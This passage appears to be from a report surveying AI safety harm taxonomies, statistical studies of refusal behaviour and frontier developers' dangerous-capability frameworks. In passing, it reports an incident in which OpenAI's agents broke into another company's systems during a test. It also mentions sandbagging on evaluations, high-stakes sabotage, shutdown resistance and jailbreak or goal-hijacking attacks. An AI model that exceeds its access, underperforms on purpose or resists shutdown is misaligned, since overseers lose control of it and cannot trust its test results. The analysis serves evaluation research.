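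Translating between two taxonomies is harder when they divide the subject on different principles. SalamahBench combines prompts from nine existing datasets, relabelled with AILuminate's hazards. One of these datasets, X-Safety, has 14 categories, some based on the type of harm and others on the method of attack, such as goal hijacking, where a user tries to make a model abandon its instructions. Ten of the 14 went into a residual group called "Others", so a prompt about physical harm and an attempt at goal hijacking can get the same label despite having little in common. Abdelnasser and colleagues left "Others" out of the average they used to compare models across dialects, so a weakness confined to that group would not affect the comparison.

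The researchers also discarded other information. One dataset rated each prompt on several kinds of harm, and they kept only the highest-rated kind. Another recorded levels of severity, which they dropped because their test distinguished only safe from unsafe. For a third, they used Qwen3Guard to assign provisional categories, then moved every prompt it had classified as politically sensitive into "Defamation". The two categories have quite different definitions. Qwen3Guard's covers false claims about historical events, for instance, while AILuminate's "Defamation" requires damage to a living person's reputation. The researchers checked the prompts by hand and found that they fit "Defamation", but another evaluator couldn't safely reuse the mapping on new prompts.

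### Harmonised categories across cultures

In *A Taxonomy of Safety*, Rastegar, Hangya and colleagues (2026) merge existing schemes into a single two-level taxonomy to try to avoid repeated translation between them. They intend it to help researchers choose suitable benchmarks and classify new ones. To test whether the categories transfer to other cultures, they translated datasets covering every top-level category into French, German, Italian and Spanish. Native speakers reviewed a sample and found no major cultural mismatches.

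This supports reusing English prompts in those languages, but it is weaker evidence that the categories are universal. All four are major languages of western Europe, where laws and attitudes to many of these subjects are fairly similar. The reviewers also started from translated examples, so they could object to a prompt that made no sense in their culture but were unlikely to notice a harm that English benchmarks omit. A stronger test would be to have people in several countries collect and group their own examples before comparing the groups. The need for vulgarity in Polish, or the category of disrupting social order that AIR-Bench took from Chinese policies, would show up in that test but not in a review of translations.

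### How WordNet became a default

Researchers on word senses have shared a standard, WordNet, for decades. The psychologist George Miller started it at Princeton in the mid-1980s to study how people organise words in memory, not to give programs a list of senses to choose from. But it was free and easy for computers to use, and it covered much of the English vocabulary. Once the SemCor team had labelled a corpus with WordNet senses, anyone who wanted to use that corpus or compare results with earlier work had a reason to use WordNet too. The first Senseval used Hector's carefully written entries, but the second, in 2001, used WordNet for English.

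The shared inventory made it possible to measure progress, but many of its distinctions were too fine for people to apply consistently. A later project, OntoNotes, merged WordNet senses until labellers agreed about 90% of the time. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues similarly reduced 12 hazards to seven. In both cases, people kept the standard as a reference and changed its categories to suit their work.

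AILuminate has an advantage over WordNet because it was designed for evaluation from the start, but only for evaluating text conversations with general-purpose chat systems. The AI Alliance lists further applications, longer conversations and new hazard categories among the areas where AILuminate could improve. Meanwhile, other work increasingly builds on its existing list of hazards. The draft of a second MLCommons benchmark, which tests whether users can get around a model's safeguards, keeps the same hazards, and developers have trained guard models such as Llama Guard 4 and PolyGuard on versions of the list.

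These tools can also affect which categories a benchmark keeps. Abdelnasser and colleagues adopted AILuminate's hazards for SalamahBench so that others could compare their results, but they dropped specialised advice because existing guard models couldn't reliably judge whether a reply contained an adequate disclaimer. A clinic in Cairo that wanted to know whether an Arabic chatbot gives dangerous medical advice would find no score for that in SalamahBench.

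## Whether harm categories predict how models behave

A shared list of categories makes results easier to compare, but models may not treat the requests in a category alike. If harm categories were only a convenience for evaluators, a model's writing a phishing email would be no better evidence that it would help with other frauds than that it would help with malware. Researchers can test this by comparing the results of many models on the same items.

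### Item response theory and factor analysis

Category averages alone can mislead. Suppose that a model passes 90% of harassment items and 60% of cybercrime items. It may handle the two harms differently, or the cybercrime items may simply be harder for every model. Item response theory, a method from the study of human exams, separates these possibilities by estimating the difficulty of each item. In its two-parameter version, the probability that model *i* passes item *j* is

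*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ)))

Here *θ*ᵢ is the model's ability, which in a safety test means its tendency to respond safely. The item's difficulty, *b*ⱼ, is the ability at which a model has an even chance of passing. The item's discrimination, *a*ⱼ, is how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point. The table applies the formula to two invented models and three invented items.

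| Item | *a* | *b* | Cautious model (*θ* = 1) | Lax model (*θ* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request for a bomb recipe | 2 | −1 | 98% | 88% |
| The same request inside a story | 2 | 1 | 50% | 12% |
| Request with ambiguous wording | 0.5 | 0 | 62% | 50% |

The second item separates the two models much better than the third does. The cautious model also has the better chance on every item, as it would on any item with positive discrimination. If the lax model regularly did better on one group of items, such as requests for song lyrics, no choice of difficulties could explain it. We would need to give each model a second ability, as multidimensional versions of the theory do.

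Factor analysis does something similar with whole test scores. It looks at how scores correlate across many models and searches for a small number of unobserved dimensions, or factors, that would produce those correlations. If the models that do well on one test of refusal also do well on another, a single factor may account for both results. Factors, like clusters, come without names, so researchers name each one by looking at which tests it affects most.

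### One tendency to refuse, or several

*HarmBench* (2024) is a collection of harmful requests with two taxonomies. One sorts the requests into seven harm domains, which its designers based on the usage policies of four AI companies and on research about misuse. Surprisingly, it classifies encouraging self-harm as harassment but encouraging suicide as an illegal activity, and it puts illegal drugs in the same domain as chemical and biological weapons. The other taxonomy sorts requests by form. Standard requests ask for something harmful directly, contextual requests embed it in a longer scenario, and copyright requests, which are a category in both taxonomies, ask for protected text such as lyrics.

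Kaiyom and colleagues included HarmBench in *HELM Safety* to measure how well jailbreaking techniques work, and did not claim that it measures a single tendency to refuse. But anyone who uses average scores to compare how reliably models refuse assumes something of the kind. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, using the results of 81 models on 398 HarmBench items. They chose HarmBench because nearly every model passed nearly every item in the three other *HELM Safety* datasets that might measure refusal. They counted a reply as a pass only if both grader models gave it a perfect score.

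The researchers set aside a fifth of the results, fitted several statistical models to the rest, and checked how well each model predicted the results they had set aside. Their main measure was log-loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the statistical model gave to the actual result, so lower is better. Giving every result a 67% chance of being a pass, which was the average pass rate, would produce a log-loss of about 0.63.

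| How the statistical model groups the items | Factors | Log-loss on held-out results |
|---|---|---|
| All items together (best version) | 1 | 0.322 |
| No groups given in advance | 2 to 10 | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| By form of request | 3 | 0.258 |
| By harm domain | 7 | 0.255 |

A log-loss of 0.322 corresponds to giving the actual result a probability of about 72%, and 0.258 to about 77%, so three factors predict noticeably better than one. Seven factors improve on three by only 0.003, less than the typical variation between random splits of the data. Stewart and colleagues prefer the three-factor version because it is simpler, but they write that the data "do not single out a true count" of dimensions. An evaluator therefore can't cite their audit as proof that either the three forms or the seven harm domains are the real categories.

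The one-factor log-loss of 0.322 may not be the lowest possible, because the software probably missed the best solution when fitting a related version of the model. That version, the ordinary two-parameter one, had a one-factor log-loss of 0.470, worse than the 0.330 of a simpler version in which every item has the same discrimination. The simpler version is a special case of the two-parameter version, so the two-parameter version should fit the training data at least as well, but the published fit statistics imply that it fitted them much worse. The 0.322 comes from a third version, which also gives each item a minimum chance of a pass. But the simpler version also improves a lot with three factors, from 0.330 to 0.263, so the evidence against a single factor does not depend on the faulty fit.

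Stewart and colleagues also compared 21 models from OpenAI with 11 from Anthropic. If one tendency explained all the results, two models with the same ability would have the same chance of passing any given item, whoever built them. Thirteen items failed this check when the researchers matched models on the single score, but only one failed when they matched models separately on standard, contextual and copyright items.

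A single score could create such differences. If one company's models are better at refusing copyright requests and the other's are better at refusing everything else, two models with equal overall scores will differ on many individual items, even if nothing is unusual about those items. However, the researchers estimated the separate abilities from the same items they were checking, so these estimates could have absorbed real differences between the companies. When they matched models by harm domain instead, two items still failed, both about cybercrime.

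### Why copyright stands apart

In the three-factor version, abilities on standard and contextual requests correlate at 0.785. Copyright correlates less with both, at 0.451 with standard requests and 0.603 with contextual ones. Across the seven harm domains, correlations between the six other than copyright are mostly between 0.65 and 0.85, while those between copyright and the rest range from 0.34 to 0.64. A model's record on cybercrime therefore predicts its record on chemical weapons fairly well, but is less useful for predicting whether it will reproduce a copyrighted novel.

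Stewart and colleagues suggest that copyright results depend mostly on what a model memorised in training. A model that has not memorised a song can't recite it, even if it is willing to. So an evaluator who wants to measure willingness to refuse has good reason to score copyright separately.

Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, though. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) tested a guard model on four topics removed from its training data. The model did about as well on three of them as if it had been trained on them, but its accuracy on copyright fell to 62.2%. A guard model only labels prompts and doesn't reproduce text. Its accuracy more likely fell because a request for song lyrics sounds harmless and has little in common with requests about violence or crime.

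Copyright may also account for much of how well the seven harm domains predicted behavior in the audit. Stewart and colleagues found that separating standard from contextual requests still improved predictions after they removed the copyright items, from 0.293 to 0.278. They did not report the same test for the six remaining harm domains, so we can't tell from the audit whether sorting the other requests by harm improves predictions.

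*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) suggests that harm categories may not improve predictions of model behavior much. The researchers tested 16 models, most of them at several settings, on a benchmark with 18 harm categories that do not include copyright. The first factor accounted for 7.37 times as much variation as the second. They had decided beforehand to treat safety as a single dimension if this ratio was above 3. On a second benchmark the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline.

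They also looked at the variation in replies that each model's general safety and each prompt's difficulty didn't explain. If categories mattered, this unexplained variation should have been clearly correlated between prompts in the same category. The average correlation was 0.027 within categories and 0.004 between them, so knowing that two prompts were both about theft added almost nothing to predictions of how a model would reply. The set of models may exaggerate this result, since some Grok models gave unsafe replies several times as often as most of the others, and large overall differences make a general factor easier to find.

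The 18 categories still differed in difficulty. On average, models responded safely to 86.5% of prompts about child abuse and 97.8% of prompts seeking personal information. So a developer can use categories to find where models fail most often, even when the categories explain little about how one model differs from another.

### Three factors across eight benchmarks

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 models on eight benchmarks. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They chose three factors and named them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

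| Benchmark | What it should test | Scoring method | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
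| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | Automatic comparison with reference answers | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Harm that depends on context | String matching | Contextual harm |

Five of these benchmarks are supposed to test whether models refuse harmful requests, but they are spread over all three factors. Do-Not-Answer's label is the most clearly misleading. Models that did well on it tended to do well on TruthfulQA, and the truthfulness factor had almost no correlation with refusal strictness (0.01). This may be because a good reply to some of its prompts corrects a false assumption instead of refusing. Despite its label, Do-Not-Answer would be a poor choice as a second measure of what HarmBench measures.

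The third factor may partly reflect how the benchmarks score replies. Only AdvBench and Health-ORSC use string matching, which looks for set phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". A model that often uses these phrases could do well on both for reasons unrelated to harm. AdvBench's supposed subject is also closer to HarmBench's than to health questions. Scoring methods match the factors throughout the table, since language models grade all four benchmarks in the first group and none of the others.

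A shared scoring method does not fully explain the first group. Models score higher on OR-Bench-Hard by answering and on the others by refusing, so a real difference in strictness would put OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end of the factor, and it is there. String matching does not fully explain the third factor either, because that factor has a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness. Having a language model grade the same replies to AdvBench and Health-ORSC would test this directly. If AdvBench then grouped with HarmBench, the third factor would largely be an artefact.

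Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they can't clearly decide between two factors and three. One of their criteria favoured two in a separate analysis of the individual items. They are more confident that one factor is not enough, partly because models that refused more of the harmful requests in HarmBench and SORRY-Bench also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones in OR-Bench-Hard. Scores on OR-Bench-Hard had correlations of between −0.67 and −0.77 with scores on the other two benchmarks.

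Even that result may depend on the choice of models and prompts. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), another large comparison of models, the correlation between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones was only −0.032. If stricter models always refused more harmless requests and complied with fewer harmful ones, the correlation would have been strongly negative.

### Signals inside the models

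Researchers can also look for categories in a model's internal activity rather than its scores. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, studied three fairly small models and 11 harm categories. For each category, they wrote 100 pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless, such as a plan for growing illegal cannabis and a plan for growing tomatoes. A model represents each prompt internally as a long list of numbers. They averaged the difference between the harmful and harmless lists to get a direction for each category, and did the same with pairs from every category to get a direction for harm in general.

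The researchers subtracted the general direction from each category's direction and added the remainder to the model's processing of harmless instructions. They then asked the model whether each instruction could cause harm. The remainders for hate and adult content made it answer "yes" much more often, while those for several other categories had little effect. Ranking the categories by the size of this effect gave nearly the same order in all three models, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.97.

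This suggests that these models share some distinctions between harms, besides a general signal. But the method produces a direction for any category the researchers choose, because they sort the prompts by category first. The direction may reflect subject matter as well as harm. In one pair, the harmful prompt asks for a pornographic screenplay and the harmless one for a romantic drama. Adding the difference to a harmless instruction might only make it seem sexual, and the model may have learned to classify sexual requests as harmful.

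The internal signals also did not translate directly into behaviour. In one model, Qwen, the leftover for hate increased judgments of harm by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1% of the instructions. The leftover for illegal activity increased judgments of harm by only 5.1 points but made it refuse 7.1%. The boundary in how a model represents requests may therefore differ from the boundary in what it refuses.

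### Goodman's problem and transfer between categories

Correlations show which failures occur together in existing models. Training experiments can show whether a model that learns to refuse one harm also refuses another. Researchers use both to learn when examples of one kind support a prediction about new cases.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that whether known examples support predictions about new ones depends on how we describe them. Call an object "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so those emeralds alone can't determine which description we should use for predictions. Yet we expect emeralds first examined after that date to be green, not blue. Goodman called predicates like "green" projectible, meaning that known cases support predictions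 about unknown ones. He answered that people have a long record of making predictions with "green" and none with "grue". Past practice therefore helps determine which categories to trust.

Similarly, the examples used to train a model to refuse harassment fit both the rule "refuse harassment" and the rule "refuse harmful requests". In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how such training generalises. They began with a small model that gave harmful replies to 92.1% of 240 HarmBench requests. They then trained copies of it on 500 ordinary helpful replies and 500 safe replies to harmful requests. The harmful requests covered many subjects for some copies, and only harassment or only illegal acts for others.

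The researchers removed any harassment examples that also concerned weapons and any examples of illegal acts that also concerned misinformation. This let them test each narrowly trained model on a harm absent from its safety training. They repeated the experiment with four sets of principles for writing the safe replies, based on consequentialism, duty-based ethics, virtue ethics and obedience to humans.

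| Training | Harm tested | Harmful replies before training | After narrow training | After broad training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment only | Chemical and biological | 97.6% | 32% to 44% | 8% to 14% |
| Illegal acts only | Misinformation | 90.7% | 13% to 29% | 3% to 24% |

For each set of principles, narrow training produced 60% to 93% of the improvement that broad training did, so the models had learned something wider than "refuse harassment". But a model trained only on harassment still helped with at least three in ten chemical and biological requests, so an evaluator could not safely infer its behaviour on such requests from its harassment score.

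The result also depended on the principles. With the same harassment prompts, the consequentialist version gave harmful replies to 32% of chemical and biological requests, and the virtue-ethics version to 44%. Among the broadly trained models, the virtue-ethics version did better than the consequentialist one on these requests. How well training transfers therefore depends on more than how closely two harms are related.

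HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so some of the improvement could come from general caution. The researchers give some evidence that the models learned more than caution. For example, the consequentialist and duty-based versions became more likely to endorse statements from the matching ethical theory. The researchers left out copyright requests because even their broadly trained models did badly on them.

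The form of a request can affect a model's response more than the kind of harm does. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports experiments on models that answer questions about an image or point to something in it. Training a model to refuse directly harmful requests raised its refusal rate for biased pointing requests to 73.4%, even though the training included no safety examples about bias. Training on bias alone raised the refusal rate for directly harmful pointing requests to 78.5% on one benchmark but only 25.6% on another.

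Training models to refuse harmful questions barely increased their refusals of harmful pointing requests. Training them on pointing requests increased refusals of both, though the models also refused more harmless questions. An evaluator who tested only questions could therefore conclude that a model refuses a harm when it has learned to refuse only one way of asking for it. These findings fit the HarmBench audit, in which three forms of request predicted results almost as well as seven harm domains did.

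### Prediction and accountability

Models' behaviour can show that a category is too broad for a particular inference, as with copyright and perhaps hate speech. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* reports that models strongly protect racial and religious groups, sometimes by refusing harmless prompts that mention them, but that attacks targeting disabled people succeed substantially more often. A single score for hate speech would hide this difference.

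This is probably because training data contains more examples about the groups that get the most public attention. If so, the boundary depends on which examples developers collected, and a new dataset could remove it from the next generation of models even if the harms stayed the same. Whole categories can also depend on training data. Developers train models on examples sorted by their own taxonomies, so a category may predict behaviour partly because it was used in training.

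Conversely, a real difference between harms may not appear in the results. Item response theory and factor analysis rely on differences between models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed items on which every model got the same result, because those items give no information about how models differ. If every model refused every request for child sexual abuse material, these methods would find no factor for it. That would not mean it is the same harm as fraud, or that evaluators can stop testing for it.

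Whether to merge two categories whose scores rise and fall together depends on how the evaluator will use the results. Someone who needs a quick comparison of models can merge them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated the three abilities in their study with three tests of 25 items each, less than 2% of the full set. Someone who has to explain a model's failures to victims, courts or the staff who must fix them may need to keep the categories separate.

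High correlations don't remove this need, because they measure how models compare with each other, not how often they fail. The suicide and cybercrime categories could rank models in the same order even if every model failed ten times as often on suicide. Muse Spark 1.2, one of the models tested in *Safety for Whom?*, was disproportionately weak on psychological harm despite its low overall rate of unsafe replies. An investigator looking into psychological harm to one of its users would need its record in that category, even if the category hadn't improved predictions about other models.

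## Dangerous-capability categories

Developers build dangerous-capability categories by starting from a disaster they want to prevent, whereas a harm category can start from examples of what people ask for. They write a threat model for the disaster and work out which abilities an AI model would need. Then they choose test items as proxies for those abilities and set a threshold above which the model needs extra safeguards.

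### From a disaster to a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) takes each of these steps for biological weapons. OpenAI wants to prevent a rise in attacks by terrorists and other non-state actors using known agents. It divides the path to such an attack into five stages, from forming the idea to releasing the agent. A model would need abilities such as supplying expert knowledge and helping someone work out why a laboratory procedure has failed. Specialists wrote the tests that cover the five stages.

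A model reaches the "High" threshold if it would enable a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) to make a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole engineering process without human involvement when connected to suitable equipment.

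OpenAI measures the help a novice gets from a model against what the same person could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. If OpenAI instead compared each new model with the best one already on sale, each might add only a little and none might ever cross the threshold, even as novices became steadily more dangerous. Under a separate rule, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model at the same level without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the other developer and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

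Evaluators can't test a model by having it help make a weapon, so they use proxies. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several. In one, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. Another measures whether a model can invent new methods in computational biology, on the grounds that open-ended creativity might lead to dangerous research that is hard to anticipate. The first proxy is fairly close to the ability that matters, since much of the practical work is the same whatever the organism. The second is less close, and a high score could mean only that the model is good at computational biology.

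The threat model also affects how evaluators should combine the results. Suppose a model gives adequate help 90% of the time at four of the five stages and 10% of the time at the fifth. Its average is 74%. But if an attacker needs help at every stage, and success at one stage doesn't affect success at another, the chance of adequate help throughout is 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or less than 7%. For an attacker who already knows how to do the fifth stage, the chance is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. An evaluator therefore can't tell how dangerous a score is without saying who the attacker is and what that person can already do.

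OpenAI decides in advance what score on each automated test would indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. An internal committee then considers the scores along with other evidence, such as experts' attempts to misuse the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability but can't establish it. A model that can't answer basic questions about laboratory work is unlikely to make a novice dangerous, but one that answers them all may still fail to help with the practical work. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out.

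### The first model at the Critical level

OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, a decision that shows how much judgment is needed to decide whether test results meet a threshold. To reach that level by finding unknown flaws, a model must succeed against "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. The model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor and also used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and took full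 control of a well-protected operating system.

These results are impressive, but they cover only a few systems and the threshold concerns many, so OpenAI had to infer that a model able to break a modern browser could also break, say, the software that runs a power station. The inference seems reasonable because browsers are among the most heavily attacked and defended programs in the world. It could still be wrong, but OpenAI had a practical reason to draw it early, since underestimating Astra could have done far more damage than overestimating it.

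Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must halt development of a model it rates Critical in cybersecurity until it has specified suitable safeguards. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had stopped some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold because of the early evidence about Astra and an incident in which its agents had broken into another company's systems during a test. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it released Astra with stricter monitoring and protections on 3 September, two days after announcing that the model was Critical. OpenAI could therefore release a Critical model, but it had to judge whether its safeguards were good enough, which is a different question from what the model can do.

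### The categories in four frameworks

Three leading developers and the European Union each have a list of severe dangers from AI models. Version 2 of OpenAI's list dates from April 2025, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, shows that the company still assesses models in the same three categories. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is at version 3.1, from April 2026. The EU's list is in the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which providers sign voluntarily.

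| Framework | Categories | What qualifies a danger for the list | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Five published criteria | Removed in April 2025 |
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; high-stakes sabotage; automated research (as listed in version 3.0) | Potential for catastrophe | Not listed |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and misalignment | A path to severe harm | Added in September 2025 |
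| *Safety and Security Chapter* | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | The code names four, and providers must look for others | Listed since July 2025 |

OpenAI gives the most explicit criteria for putting a capability on its list. The capability must have a plausible causal path to severe harm, which the company defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Evaluators must be able to measure the capability. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

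Two of these criteria, that the harm be measurable and that it be new, have little to do with how dangerous a capability is. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its main list to a list of "Research Categories" in 2025, explaining that nobody can fully study how nuclear weapons are made without classified information. A model that could help a terrorist build a nuclear bomb would be just as dangerous if nobody could measure that ability. The requirement that the harm be new also excludes dangers that existed before AI, however many people they kill. Both exclusions make sense for a company deciding which capabilities to test before each release, because it can act only on what it can measure and need not hold back a new model over every old danger.

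The lists also change as developers learn more. OpenAI's first version had a category called "Model Autonomy". Version 2 split it into three: self-improvement, the ability to carry out long series of actions without direction, and the ability to survive and copy itself. Only self-improvement is on the main list. OpenAI said that it posed a distinct danger and needed different tests, and that the threat models for the other two were not yet mature enough. OpenAI split the category mainly because it had separated the paths to harm, whereas a lexicographer splits a sense after finding that its citations differ.

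Google DeepMind builds its framework on "Critical Capability Levels". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent summary, describes these as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further mitigations. When the company introduced the framework in 2024, it said it had looked for paths to severe harm and then for the minimum ability a model would need to play a part in them. In the September 2025 revision, Google DeepMind (2025) narrowed its definitions to the threats that warrant the strictest governance. In April 2026 it added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some domains.

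Anthropic has changed how it uses its capability thresholds. According to GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 policy tied each capability level to required safeguards. Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy in February, saying that it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The current text includes recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. GovAI thinks it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow, but says the effect will depend on how the company applies the changes. A category that once triggered a fixed response may now serve partly to organise an argument about risk.

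One of the categories in version 3.0, high-stakes sabotage, depends partly on how a model is used. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, as well as some capacity to act on their own and deceive. The same model could therefore fall in this category at a company that lets it run the servers but not at one that uses it to proofread letters.

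### Whether manipulation belongs on the list

The frameworks disagree most clearly about manipulation. The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion and set the Critical level at content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Version 2 dropped the category. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't meet its criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would keep banning the use of its products to manipulate political views and keep investigating influence operations. It didn't say which of the five criteria persuasion failed, but it referred to its definition of severe harm, and harm on the scale of thousands of deaths is hard to trace to a persuasive chatbot.

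A critic accepted in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that society has to respond to persuasion, but denied that this excused OpenAI. The critic also objected that the company had not kept persuasion even as a research category, where it put nuclear weapons. This complaint is fair, because OpenAI chose to do more research on other capabilities when it was unsure how to measure their danger, and it could have done the same for persuasion.

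Five months later, Google DeepMind added manipulation. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the company's definition, which covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests, some with human participants.

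The EU had already settled the matter for companies that sign its code. They must always assess four specified risks, including harmful manipulation, and must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Influence over an election is easy to classify as a risk to fundamental rights even if nobody dies.

OpenAI therefore has two lists. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the EU code and a Californian law, includes harmful manipulation, with influence operations and election interference as examples. It also puts nuclear and radiological weapons in the same category as biological and chemical ones, although OpenAI repeats that it can't fully study nuclear weapons. The severity threshold is lower too, because the definition includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or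 $1 billion in damage.

OpenAI's treatment of manipulation is a strong test of whether purposes shape these categories. With the same models and much the same evidence, the company includes manipulation when it wants to meet its legal obligations and leaves it out when it wants to manage the risks it considers most severe. However, including it has changed less than one might expect. OpenAI divides cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control into three tiers each and describes what a model can do at each tier. It sets no tiers for manipulation, so no test result can trigger a safeguard. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and expects monitoring after release to work better than tests beforehand.

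The disagreement between OpenAI and Google DeepMind looks different, because both companies wrote their main frameworks to prevent severe harm from their own models. They probably disagree about some facts. If experiments with human participants can predict how well a model would manipulate people in a real election, then manipulation is measurable, and Google DeepMind is right to test for it before release. If success depends mostly on who controls the accounts and how many people see the messages, monitoring may be the better approach. Research could settle this, but not how much election interference is as bad as a thousand deaths. A developer needs some answer to that question before it can apply a single definition of severe harm to both election interference and deaths.

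### What it means for a model to have a capability

All four lists rely on the idea that models have capabilities, and the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin ask what that means in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). They adapt an old account of human ability. Roughly, a model that would reliably succeed at something if it "tried" is capable of doing it. A pianist who declines to play at a party is still able to play, and a model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may likewise be able to explain it.

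OpenAI's procedures fit this account well. OpenAI tests a version of each model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, gives it the best available tools, and tries to approximate everything a determined attacker could get out of it. It still treats the result as a lower bound. It also studies "sandbagging", where a model does worse on a test than it would in real use, so that failing the test is not evidence that the model lacks the ability.

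The account leaves the evaluator to decide how often a model must succeed, and under what conditions, to count as doing something "reliably". Suppose a model writes a working attack on a program in 5% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who can run 50 of them and check each within seconds has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of getting at least one that works, so for this attacker the model effectively has the capability. A model with the same success rate would be much less useful to someone whose attempts each take three months in a laboratory, and for that person it may not effectively have the capability.

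Test conditions matter just as much. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of fairly small models. The models then knew much less about the subject, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities. But they could still use the dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt, as it might with a search tool. Whether these models "can" answer a question about a pathogen therefore depends on whether the evaluator lets them look things up.

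An evaluator takes the action, the conditions and the success rate from her threat model. Once she has specified them, whether a model has the capability is a matter of fact. Most harm categories are less objective. If two evaluators disagree about whether a reply is "rude", for example, there may be no experiment that would settle it.

### General ability and specific abilities

Harding and Sharadin's account applies to any action one can describe, including writing a sonnet about a tractor, but it doesn't show which actions belong together. Perhaps results across many tests would reveal a few basic abilities that developers could use as their categories.

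Some results suggest that one general ability explains most of the variation in language models' test scores. In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), David Ilić applied factor analysis to the scores of 1,232 models on one public leaderboard and 88 on another, and found a single factor that accounted for 85% of the variance. But in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues found that three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, explained the results of 29 models on 27 tasks better than one did.

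The two results come from different models and tests. Leaderboards include both tiny and very large models, and large overall differences make a general factor easier to find, as with the safety tests across languages. Many models on such leaderboards are also variants of a few originals, so 1,232 of them provide less evidence than 1,232 independent models would. Neither result shows how the strongest models differ from each other, which is what a developer near a threshold needs to know.

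General ability is still useful as a warning, because a jump in a new model's general score gives a developer reason to repeat the tests for specific dangers. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card, has a section on an "OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index" directly after its section on threats from AI self-improvement. The name suggests a version of the research organisation Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmark scores into one.

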